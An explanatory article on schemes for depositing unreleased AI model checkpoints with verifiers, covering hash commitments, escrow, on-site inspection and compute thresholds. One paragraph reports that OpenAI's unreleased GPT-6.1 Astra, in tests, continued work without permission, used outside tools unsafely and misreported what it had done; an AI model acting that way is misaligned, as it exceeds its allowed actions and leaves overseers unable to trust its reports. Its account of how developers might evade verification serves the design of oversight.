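# Depositing unreleased AI models with a verifier for inspection

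## What an unreleased checkpoint is and what it means to deposit one

Depositing an AI model means giving an outside body, the verifier, access to a copy of the model or to a record that fixes its exact contents, so that the verifier can check the developer's claims about it. The proposals concern models that the developer, a company or a state, has not released. The verifier may be national or international. It might want to know how capable a secret model is, whether the developer trained it within agreed limits, or whether the model shown to inspectors is the one that staff use every day.

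Most of this has only been proposed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways countries could check on each other's AI work and judged that the vast majority needed years of research before anyone could use them. They were still hopeful, because physical access to a data centre can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

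### Weights, checkpoints and training compute

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program converts text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Anyone with the weights, the program and enough chips can run the model, and can also remove its safeguards by training it further.

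A model's weights start out random, and training sets them. The computer predicts the next word in some text, compares the prediction with the real word, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. In post-training, developers keep adjusting the same weights by other methods, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

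During training, the developer periodically saves the model's weights to disk. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and one training run can produce a great many. A deposit scheme therefore has to specify which checkpoint to deposit, since "the model" could mean any of them. The choice matters a good deal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi, concludes from figures Pachocki published that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training. If that is right, a checkpoint saved at the end of pretraining would have given a verifier a poor idea of the finished model.

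Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Many proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer must declare or deposit a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, gives two reasons for starting with compute: large training runs need big physical installations, which are easier to watch than data or algorithms, and an inspector can measure what those installations do. Compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability, though, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same arithmetic. Each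 year, more capable models can be trained below a fixed threshold.

### What outsiders can learn about a model they cannot touch

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, test the model in private, study its internal workings and retrain it. When a developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, outsiders can still send the model thousands of questions and compare the answers with the company's claims. Outsiders cannot inspect or query an unreleased model, even though its developer may be using it heavily inside the company.

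OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says that in some tests the model carried on with work without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to give users an accurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) also reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. This is OpenAI's account of its own tests. It is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company's product, but an outsider cannot find out how often the model misreported its actions or whether a different test would have found something worse. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já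 são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers can test that model themselves, but they cannot run the same tests on GPT-6.1 to see what changed.

Outsiders were able to check the mathematics results of the same autumn, even though the model that produced them was unreleased. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had set the model roughly 4,000 problems and disclosed neither the model's name nor the prompts. Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers over a sign error and revised fourteen others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* recounts. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming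 language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

A reader can, however, judge a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. Judging the model itself takes other evidence. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which number in the thousands by the company's account, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without them, nobody outside the company can work out how reliable the model is or which sorts of problems it fails on. Correct proofs also don't show whether the model would stay within its permissions if someone gave it access to a bank's computers. The model was still not public at the end of November.

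Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has a similar case. On 20 November its mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He had found it while working with an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day a group of independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof-checkers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

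Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies hold models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that some staff want to keep future models internal permanently. Her sources are anonymous, but OpenAI has said publicly that the system behind its September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship product at the time (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*). Mills also attributes several of the industry's most alarming safety incidents to unreleased models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

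Pachocki wrote his essay to tell outsiders more, and its limits are a fair argument for deposits. He published OpenAI's internal measurements of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. The average loss over a long text is the cross-entropy, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Outsiders welcomed the figures but had trouble interpreting them. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, OpenAI conceded that its sample of unseen text was small, and thezvi pointed out that developers cut text into word-fragments in different ways, which shifts the score. A verifier with access to the checkpoints could settle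 most of these questions in an afternoon by running every model on the same text and scoring them all by the same rule.

### Four forms of deposit

The proposals differ mainly in how much leaves the developer's hands. The table runs from the least revealing form to the most revealing.

| Form of deposit | The developer holds | The verifier holds | The verifier can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment only | The weights | A short fingerprint of the file | Tell later whether a given file is the declared one |
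| Encrypted weights in escrow | The weights, and often the key or part of it | A locked copy, sometimes through a third party | Do nothing until the agreed conditions arise; after that, everything |
| Inspection where the weights already are | The weights, the machines and the building | Its own tests and the agreed results | Run the checks that both sides approved |
| Readable copy handed over | The weights | The weights | Do whatever the developer can do |

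A hash commitment uses a hash function, a public recipe that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the fingerprint begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop produces a completely different fingerprint, which begins ef537f25. Likewise, changing one weight out of a trillion from 0.1374 to 0.1375 changes the whole fingerprint of a file of weights. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights. A developer who wanted to cheat by preparing two different models with the same fingerprint would need around 2^128 attempts, about four trillion times the number of operations in the training run worked out above.

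A developer can send the verifier a 64-character fingerprint of the model file today and be bound by it for years, while revealing almost nothing about the model. Anyone who has the fingerprint can, however, check whether a leaked file is the declared model. The developer can also commit to the file in blocks, by taking a fingerprint of each block, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one remains. If the file has a million blocks, the developer can later reveal one of them and prove that it belongs to the file by showing just twenty other fingerprints.

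A fingerprint identifies a file's exact bytes but doesn't show what they represent, so a developer could commit to a file of random noise. The fingerprint also changes when an honest developer rounds a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, even though the model behaves almost identically.

Weight escrow places the model file, in encrypted form, outside the developer's sole control. If the developer keeps the key, it can refuse to open the deposit when it matters. If the verifier keeps the key, it can read the file at any time, and the developer has only its promise not to. A common answer in cryptography is to split the key into, say, five shares, any three of which will open the file, and give them to parties who are unlikely to collude. An encrypted model looks the same from outside as encrypted junk, so someone has to check the contents before the file is encrypted.

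In an on-site inspection, the weights stay at the developer's facility and the verifier goes there. The inspectors work there in an auditing environment, an isolated set of computers, and take away only the results that both sides agreed on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version that uses confidential computing, a feature of recent chips. In this version, both sides read the code in advance, the developer supplies the model and the verifier supplies the test questions, and neither learns anything about the other's input beyond the final result. The Board also mentions data centres that rival parties would build and guard jointly, in which case the weights would move to a building that neither side controls alone.

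The simplest form of deposit to describe is giving the verifier a readable copy of the checkpoint. The developer must then trust the verifier completely, as well as the verifier's computer security.

### Secrecy, theft and authenticity

Each of these forms has to meet demands for secrecy, protection from theft, and authenticity. Secrecy applies to both parties, because a developer will not want inspectors to learn the model's design or how it was trained, and a developer who sees the test questions beforehand can train the model to pass them. Protection from theft means preventing anyone, including a dishonest inspector, from stealing a file that was very expensive to produce. Authenticity means the verifier can tell whether it has been given the real model.

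Each of these requirements is easy to satisfy alone. A bare fingerprint reveals no secrets and creates nothing new to steal, but the verifier learns almost nothing about the model from it. A readable copy lets the verifier run whatever tests it likes on machines it trusts, but doubles the number of places from which a thief could take the weights. Inspection on site avoids the second copy, but the verifier then has to rely on hardware in the developer's building. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" and doubts that today's chips would keep data confidential against every state.

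Scher and Thiergart, who consider how one country could test another's model, require that the tests be effective, be secure, and run on the right model. They regard the science of such tests as immature. Even after a flawless deposit, the verifier could therefore have the correct checkpoint but no reliable way to tell whether it is dangerous.

### The four authenticity questions

The question "Is this the real model?" combines four questions, and a depositor can answer one well while lying about another. The examples are invented.

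1. Is the deposited checkpoint the same file that the developer declared? A company registers a fingerprint in March, and when inspectors arrive in June it loads a weaker model for them. The fingerprints differ and the inspectors know at once. A hash commitment answers this question almost completely, as long as the inspectors compute the second fingerprint themselves on a machine they have reason to trust.

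2. Did the checkpoint come from the declared training? The company declares a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on text that contains no virology. In truth it used twice the compute and left the virology in. It then takes an honest fingerprint of the resulting file, and in June the fingerprints match perfectly. Catching this lie takes evidence about the training itself, such as earlier checkpoints, the data, and a replay, in which the verifier runs a stretch of the declared computation again to see whether it gives the declared result.

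3. Is the checkpoint the model in actual use? The company deposits its March checkpoint truthfully, carries on with reinforcement learning through April, and moves its researchers to the April version. The verifier is now studying a model that nobody uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a hardware-protected area of the chip both during the tests and during everyday work, and comparing the weights and code in the two places. That would require some permanent check on the developer's daily operations, which is a good deal more than a deposit.

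4. Is the checkpoint the only one of its kind? The company trains two models, deposits the tamer one and runs the other in a second data centre. Here the deposited file is no help at all, since nothing in it could reveal the existence of a twin. The verifier has to look at the chips instead. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the developer shows that too few chip-hours remain for an undeclared run. Ten thousand chips over 100 days make 24 million chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm 23 million of them, the missing million is far too little to repeat a training run that needed the whole 24. It may be plenty for post-training a second copy of the declared model into something quite different.

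## Proposals to register checkpoints or place them in escrow

The most detailed rule for handing over checkpoints is in a draft treaty that would stop companies from training much stronger models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text, with notes on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that considers superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, a threat to human survival. They acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign such a treaty today.

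### Checkpoints on request

The draft would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need permission and have to accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. Existing models could receive up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already used about three times that amount to train its V3 model.

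Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take a thousand H100s about three and a half days. Before it starts, the company's government reports the run to the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, and gives the inspectorate's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The inspectorate may ask for checkpoints during the run and for the finished model at the end. It may test them, and if the results look worrying it can halt the run, or every run of that kind.

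Scher and colleagues don't settle where the checkpoints would go. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the training facility, yet the developer must provide checkpoints on request, and the inspectorate may test them either at a monitored data centre or on its own premises. An annex that hasn't been written would have to resolve this and reconcile two articles on secrecy. Article XIII bars countries from access to models they didn't train, unless the owner agrees, while Article X obliges the inspectorate to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. Presumably checkpoints are exempt from Article X, but developers would want the exemption in writing.

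The draft has a larger gap for models that companies already keep to themselves. The duty to hand over checkpoints applies only to training that begins after the treaty takes effect. A company that already had a secret model trained with 10^26 FLOP could keep using it, and would have to give inspectors a checkpoint only if it trained the model further with more than 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accepted this because, as of August 2025, they didn't think that existing models were clearly capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, an unreleased OpenAI model produced hundreds of mathematical papers.

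### Fingerprints of every checkpoint

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* would give the verifier much less information, but about far more files. Cankaya, a member of the same MIRI team, published it as a working draft so that specialists could point out mistakes. It includes example rules that the United States and China might agree on, to show what a verification system would have to check. Cankaya doesn't present them as treaty text.

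One proposed rule would require developers to report each AI system during and after training and to give at least one independent body a hash commitment to every checkpoint. The commitments would also cover the training data used between checkpoints and the scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model instructions and tools. The independent body would receive only fingerprints of the files, not the files themselves. Another rule would forbid anyone, including the developer's own staff, to use a system until it was on an approved list. Approval might depend on passing a standard set of tests.

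The clause about internal use also applies to unreleased models, which most product rules don't cover. Under it, OpenAI could not have used GPT-6.1 Astra internally before the model had passed.

Fingerprints also make it practical to cover every checkpoint. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, and saves it every hour for 100 days. The 2,400 checkpoints would take up two terabytes each, or 4.8 petabytes in total, which is a lot of data to copy into a government vault for one model. Their fingerprints would total about 154,000 characters, roughly the length of a novella.

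If an inspector later doubts a particular week of training, the company has to produce the checkpoints from the start and end of that week and the data used in between. All of these must match the fingerprints it filed at the time, so it can't make up a cleaner history afterwards. The inspector could also pick checkpoints at random, as Cankaya proposes for records of a data centre's work. If the company had filed fingerprints of junk in place of 24 of the 2,400 checkpoints, an inspector who asked to see 100 would have about a 64% chance of picking at least one of the fakes. With a single fake, the chance would be about 4%. Random checks are therefore a poor way to protect the finished model, which is the most important file, and an inspector would have to ask for it every time.

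A fingerprint doesn't preserve the file. In Cankaya's design the developer keeps all the records, and confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form, which rules out weight escrow. If the developer deletes a checkpoint, the verifier can prove that it existed and penalise the developer, but nobody can find out what the model was able to do.

### A copy that opens later

An escrowed copy survives even if the developer changes its mind. In one design for models about to be released, the developer first makes a fingerprint part of each version's public name, so that customers can tell whether the "Model 4.5" they use today is the one they used yesterday. It then runs its safety tests inside a secure enclave, which records every question and answer and signs the record. Finally, it places the same file in escrow and sets a schedule in advance for publishing it. The schedule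 might depend on a condition, such as public models having become at least as dangerous in every category that the developer tracks.

Once the model file is public, anyone can compute its fingerprint, ask it the same questions and check whether the developer reported its tests honestly. Until then, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the model with the published fingerprint gave a particular answer. These are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true which reveal nothing else.

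The design ends in publication and covers only models that the developer has made available to others. A company that kept a model for its own researchers would have no released version to name and no test report to defend. To cover such models, the design would need something like Cankaya's rule on internal use.

### Proposals that stop short of the weights

Some proposals would tell a government more about unreleased models without giving it a model file or even a fingerprint of one. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for US federal rules from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has taken over their own research and development. The reports would use figures that an auditor could check, and developers would report any material change within four business days. Since companies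 do much of that research with unreleased models, officials would learn something about what those models are doing. But if officials later suspected the figures were false, the filing alone would not show which version of the model they described.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each company, with continuing access to the training process. The evaluator wouldn't hold a copy of the weights. *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an Indian Express interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao, compares this with China's rules. Those rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public, and they give no outside evaluator a permanent place in the lab. Amodei's plan also uses the word "checkpoints", but for decision points that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities.

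The work of Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) is at an earlier stage. Their paper for the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists, is titled *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* and came out on 24 November. They ask how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and they group the methods of checking by whether they rely on oversight, proofs or infrastructure. They think the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing. For an unreleased model, a checkable claim might be "the file with this fingerprint is the only version our staff have used since March". An escrow agent could confirm that the file exists but could not tell which versions the staff use.

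| Proposal | What the developer provides | To whom | When | Trigger | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Code and data for review; checkpoints on request | International inspectorate | Before, during and after training | 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of older models | Inspectorate tests the model and can halt training |
| Cankaya | Fingerprints of all checkpoints, their data and the scaffolding | At least one independent body | During and after training | No compute threshold named | Developer needs approval before any use, including internal use |
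| Escrow with scheduled publication | Fingerprint, signed test record and the identical file | The public, at first without the file | At release | Release of a version | File becomes public on the agreed schedule |
| ARI | Figures on automated research | US government | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | Status as a "covered developer" | Officials can follow how far automation has gone |
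| Amodei's evaluator | Access inside the company | Independent evaluator | Throughout development | Decision points depend on dangerous abilities | Agreed decision points take effect |

Only the treaty draft and the scheduled escrow would make weights available to anyone outside the company, and neither covers the secret models that companies hold now.

### From sealing to opening

Suppose a company has finished a model for internal use and agrees to place it in escrow with a national verifier. This hypothetical case combines steps from several of the designs above.

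The company and the verifier first have to agree on what to deposit. The weights alone are nearly useless, because whoever opens the deposit will also need the program that runs the model, the table that converts text into numbers, the settings, the scaffolding and a note of which chips the company used. Without the scaffolding, a model may look much weaker than it was in practice. The company gathers all this into a single bundle, and the verifier computes the bundle's fingerprint on a machine it has chosen.

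Next, someone has to check the contents before encryption makes that impossible. A company that wanted to cheat could seal an early checkpoint, which would write fluent text and pass a casual test but lack most of what the company added in post-training. Inspecting a few random blocks of the file wouldn't help, because weights are small numbers and a cheat could generate a convincing imitation.

The verifier therefore has to test the model on hard tasks before the company seals it. The company's own recent work would be one good source of tasks. If its researchers say that the model found a certain software flaw last month, the deposited copy should find it too. Success would be strong evidence that the copy is at least that capable, provided the company hadn't trained the answer into it. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the company may have brought the wrong checkpoint or the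 verifier may have set the model up badly.

The company must not be able to swap files between the test and the encryption. The simplest safeguard is to encrypt the bundle immediately after the test, on the same machine, with software whose code both sides have read. The verifier then takes a second fingerprint, of the encrypted file, so that it can recognise the file in storage. In principle the company could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted file contains the tested one. Such proofs take a great deal of computation, and Cankaya treats them as an option for when the technique matures.

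A custodian stores the locked file, while the key, perhaps split into several shares, stays elsewhere. The custodian periodically recomputes the fingerprint to check that no disk has failed. If the company updates the model every two weeks, the verifier needs a new deposit and a new test each time.

### Who may open the file, and on what trigger

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to administer, because nobody has to judge whether a condition has been met. But someone who picks a 2029 date in 2026 has to guess how dangerous the model will still be by then. If the model is published when escrow opens, underestimating the risk gives everyone access to a dangerous model. A fixed date also doesn't help an official who needs to know next week whether a model was used in an attack on a hospital.

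Waiting until public models have caught up is a safer condition, because publication would then add little to what criminals can already get. But a referee would have to compare public models with the locked-away model, using test results the company recorded years before. If the company understated the model's abilities in those tests, the condition would seem to be met too early. By the time it is actually met, the file is mostly of historical interest, and outsiders would learn whether the company had lied about an obsolete model. That could still deter lying if the penalty were large enough to matter years later.

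A verifier worried about present dangers would want the file opened after a serious incident, credible evidence of a false declaration, a refusal to admit inspectors, or the company's collapse. Only the verifier would get access, probably on an isolated set of computers. It is hard to settle who decides whether such an event has happened, because the company will dispute it, and so will its state if that state is powerful. In the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, an inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of both the United States and China, and either can veto the inspectorate's decisions. If opening the escrow followed the same procedure, either country could block it when it was the suspect.

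The draft gives each country leverage. If the United States vetoed handing over an American checkpoint, China would probably refuse to approve the next American training run. This threat might work between two countries with similar stakes, but a single company has no such leverage over its national regulator. In that case, a court order could open the file.

At the opening, the verifier takes the fingerprint of the locked file, unlocks it, takes the fingerprint of the bundle and repeats the questions from the original test. If a fingerprint doesn't match, the cause may be fraud or a damaged disk. Cankaya writes that in verification generally, a mismatch doesn't show its cause, so a cheat can blame a malfunction, while a verifier who treats every fault as cheating will soon wreck the agreement. Keeping identical copies in two places would remove most innocent explanations, but the parties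 would still need to agree beforehand on what to do about the rest.

Without a test before sealing, the scheme would have to rely on fear of discovery. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that a cheat who wants to stay hidden will hold back when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If events lead to only one deposit in twenty being opened, the penalty must be more than twenty times the gain to deter a developer from sealing junk. Few regulators could threaten that over a model worth billions. A proper test at the start would make deterrence depend far less on the penalty.

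### Compute as the trigger

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training. They use FLOP instead because the amount of computation is fairly easy to define and measure. A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument than a description, and they point to a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

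In a modern data centre, though, a run crosses these thresholds almost at once. The cluster described earlier, whose ten thousand chips together perform 10^19 operations a second, would pass 10^22 FLOP after 17 minutes and 10^24 after 28 hours of a 100-day run. If the duty began only when a run crossed a threshold, there would be no time to send an inspector. The treaty draft therefore applies the duty before the run starts and relies on the developer's estimate of the total, which the inspectors can compare with the code.

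The threshold also applies to a run, which leaves thousands of files. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. If a hundred developers each saved 2,400 checkpoints of two terabytes, depositing them all would take 480 petabytes. A workable rule would probably require fingerprints of every file and full copies of only a few, such as the finished model and any version that staff use for real work. Identifying those files requires knowing which versions staff use, so the threshold alone isn't enough.

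Training after a model has been deposited is a bigger problem. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the amount that requires a report, in less than a day. A developer could use that much computation to remove a deposited model's safeguards or teach it a narrow skill, and the registered checkpoint would then be out of date. The draft limits also apply to each run separately, and the articles don't specify whether several runs on one model are added together. A "training run" means a process that changes a model's weights, so computation used to generate training text, or to let a finished model reason for longer, wouldn't count towards the total.

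Scher and colleagues don't expect the threshold to deal with this alone. Their draft would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities, where inspectors could notice training too small to need a report. Training above the reporting threshold could use only methods from the approved list, and countries would ban research into more efficient methods. They still regard a breakthrough in fine-tuning, or in the use of computation after training, as a major risk to the agreement because it might come with little warning.

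Smaller models also catch up with earlier, larger ones. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^24 FLOP in 2025 would take 10^22 a little over four years later, and a developer could then reach it without telling anyone. A single invention can speed this up. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress.

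Scher and colleagues answer that the thresholds can move. In an emergency, the head of the inspectorate could lower them immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. The tests on checkpoints exist largely to inform these decisions, by showing the inspectorate how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of computation. The ban on research is meant to slow the decline in the computation needed to reach a given ability. The threshold therefore depends on the ban, the least popular part of the treaty. A country that wanted registration and escrow without a ban on AI research would have to divide its threshold by roughly three every year, and would soon be collecting checkpoints from universities and small firms.

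Their argument for FLOP is also weaker for a deposit than for a ban. A ban has to take effect before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do, but a deposit can wait until someone can test the model. A rule could therefore require the deposit of any model that scores above a certain mark on an agreed test, however little computation went into it. Developers would then have a reason to make their models score badly, so an outsider with access to unannounced models would have to run the test. Amodei's resident evaluator could do this. A compute threshold would still help to decide which companies need such an evaluator.

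Cankaya doubts that checking totals, such as the FLOP behind a model or the share of chips doing training, would catch a government that was developing AI in secret. A total reveals little about which model ran or what people used it for. Cankaya instead proposes that devices on the data centre's network cables record enough to identify each piece of work the chips do, and that the verifier examine samples inside the data centre.

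## Proposals to inspect models inside the developer's own facility

Under Cankaya's system, the weights and all other confidential material stay in the developer's building. The verifier requests particular records and gets back very short answers. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the developer is a government working with all its companies to break an agreement, the verifier is a rival government hoping to steal their models, and neither side trusts the other's chips.

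### From the network cable to the verdict

Suppose a researcher at the company sends a question to an internal model. The question travels down an optical fibre to a pod, a group of a few hundred AI chips, and the answer comes back along the same fibre. A network tap on the fibre copies all the traffic, splits it into blocks and computes a fingerprint of each block. The tap can't distinguish the question from a software update passing at the same moment. Cankaya wants it to be this simple, a fixed circuit that nobody can reprogram, because a device that never interprets the data gives an attacker very little to exploit.

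The tap then sends the fingerprints out of the building. An optical splitter sends the same light to both sides, so the developer can recompute every fingerprint from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap sent out nothing else. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because a dishonest manufacturer could hide stolen data in their last digits. Instead, each side records when the fingerprints arrive. The developer keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a log in which it claims, for example, that blocks 5,001 to 5,040 are the answer to request 77.

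In June the verifier picks some of March's fingerprints at random, including the one for block 5,010. The challenge enters the auditing environment over a one-way optical link. The developer then has to produce the traffic behind the fingerprint, the manifest entry, the model's weights, and the details needed to repeat the calculation: the chip type, the software version, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together.

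The auditing environment contains at least three small computer clusters: the developer trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party another. Each cluster receives all the data, puts the question and answer back together, and checks the fingerprints against those from March. It then runs the model on the question to check whether it gives the same answer, which requires a very exact replay. Software also checks whether the work followed the agreement, for instance whether the model is on the approved list, or whether the supposed question was really part of training. The clusters compare results, and a message leaves the environment only if they agree. After a clean check, the message may contain only the fingerprints that the verifier asked about.

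Cankaya's design uses three clusters because nobody can examine a finished modern chip thoroughly without destroying it. Researchers have built a hidden trojan into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which left no extra circuitry to find. Each side therefore relies on its own simple computers. The only parts that both must trust are optical ones, such as a splitter made of fused glass cores, which either side can check under a microscope.

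A computer simple enough to trust is too slow to run a large model, so it passes the heavy calculation to ordinary AI chips. It sends them the question but not the recorded answer, so that a rigged chip has to do the calculation and can't just copy the answer.

The developer fails the check outright if it can't produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match the fingerprint. If the replay gives a different answer, the developer may have lied about the model or there may have been a technical fault. If the clusters disagree, no verdict is released and both sides investigate.

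A simplified variant puts a single auditor computer, owned by the verifier, next to the developer's audit machine and uses a neutral party's computer only to settle disputes. Its tap takes a fingerprint of each whole response, so the verifier can request a response by number. This design is easier to understand and needs less equipment, but a tap that can recognise where a response ends is more complicated and so easier to attack. Cankaya keeps the simpler tap, which leaves the verifier dependent on the developer's manifest to know what it is requesting. This dependence does little harm because the clusters also check the manifest.

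### How many checks are enough

The verifier doesn't have to replay much. Suppose a share *p* of the developer's records is false. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one record in a thousand is false and the verifier makes 3,000 checks, the probability that every check misses the false records is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So if 3,000 checks find no false records, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. In general, *n* checks that find no false records rule out a false share above about 3/*n* with the same confidence.

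The formula doesn't depend on the number of records in the data centre, so 3,000 checks give the same bound for a giant facility as for a small one. But the bound is on the *share* of false records, and a small share of a giant facility's records still covers a lot of computing work. The last column of the table applies Cankaya's bounds to the reference case in his draft, a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day.

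| Clean checks | False share ruled out, at 95% confidence | Largest number of false requests a day that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | about 500 million |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | about 51 million |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | about 17 million |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% | about 5 million |

The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a false record when it examines one. This is a safe assumption when the check looks for a wrong fingerprint, but much less safe when the software has to judge what someone was using the model for. If checks recognised only half of the false records they examined, the verifier would need 6,000 checks instead of 3,000 to reach the same bound.

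### Whether another model is being withheld

The last of the four authenticity questions was whether the model the developer shows is the only one of its kind. Suppose a company runs a better, secret model for one research team, which sends it 10,000 requests a day, and the manifest attributes the answers to an approved model. Checking one of these requests would expose the lie, because the approved model wouldn't give the recorded answer. But about one in 1.7 million of the fleet's requests goes to the secret model. With 3,000 random checks a day, the verifier would have a 0.2% chance of catching one on any day and about a 47% chance over a year. If the company secretly served the model to 1% of its customers, the verifier would almost certainly find out on the first day.

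A verifier who cares about unreleased models should therefore sample internal traffic separately. If the company's staff send a million requests a day through their own pods, the secret team accounts for 1% of them, and 300 checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. The company could respond by mixing the team's requests with customers' requests, so the parties would also need a rule about which pods staff may use.

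All this concerns traffic that crosses a tap. A company could instead try to reach a hidden model by another route, such as radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks it far more realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, sending a two-terabyte model into a monitored pod would take about 500 years. But the company could still use a secret model that was already there, because a word fragment takes only about 17 bits. The same channel could carry about five million of them a day, which is plenty for a small team.

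To deal with that, the verifier can wipe the pod by filling all the machines' memory with random data and then demanding randomly chosen pieces back within a time limit. A machine that still held a hidden model would not have room for all the random data. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks. In a first trial by an engineering firm, however, wiping one rack of servers took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched, enough for fifty copies of the two-terabyte model. Keeping disks out of the pods would avoid most of the problem.

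After a wipe, the developer can get a secret model back into the pod only by sending a very large file past the tap, which it would have to explain, or by training the model inside the pod. Training is harder to monitor than answering questions because it mostly uses a separate internal network that carries far more data than the cable to the outside. Cankaya says monitoring it requires either a much larger boundary, possibly around the whole cluster, or taps on those fast internal links. Replaying training from the last checkpoint might also occupy the whole cluster. His system is therefore better at showing which models people use than which models exist.

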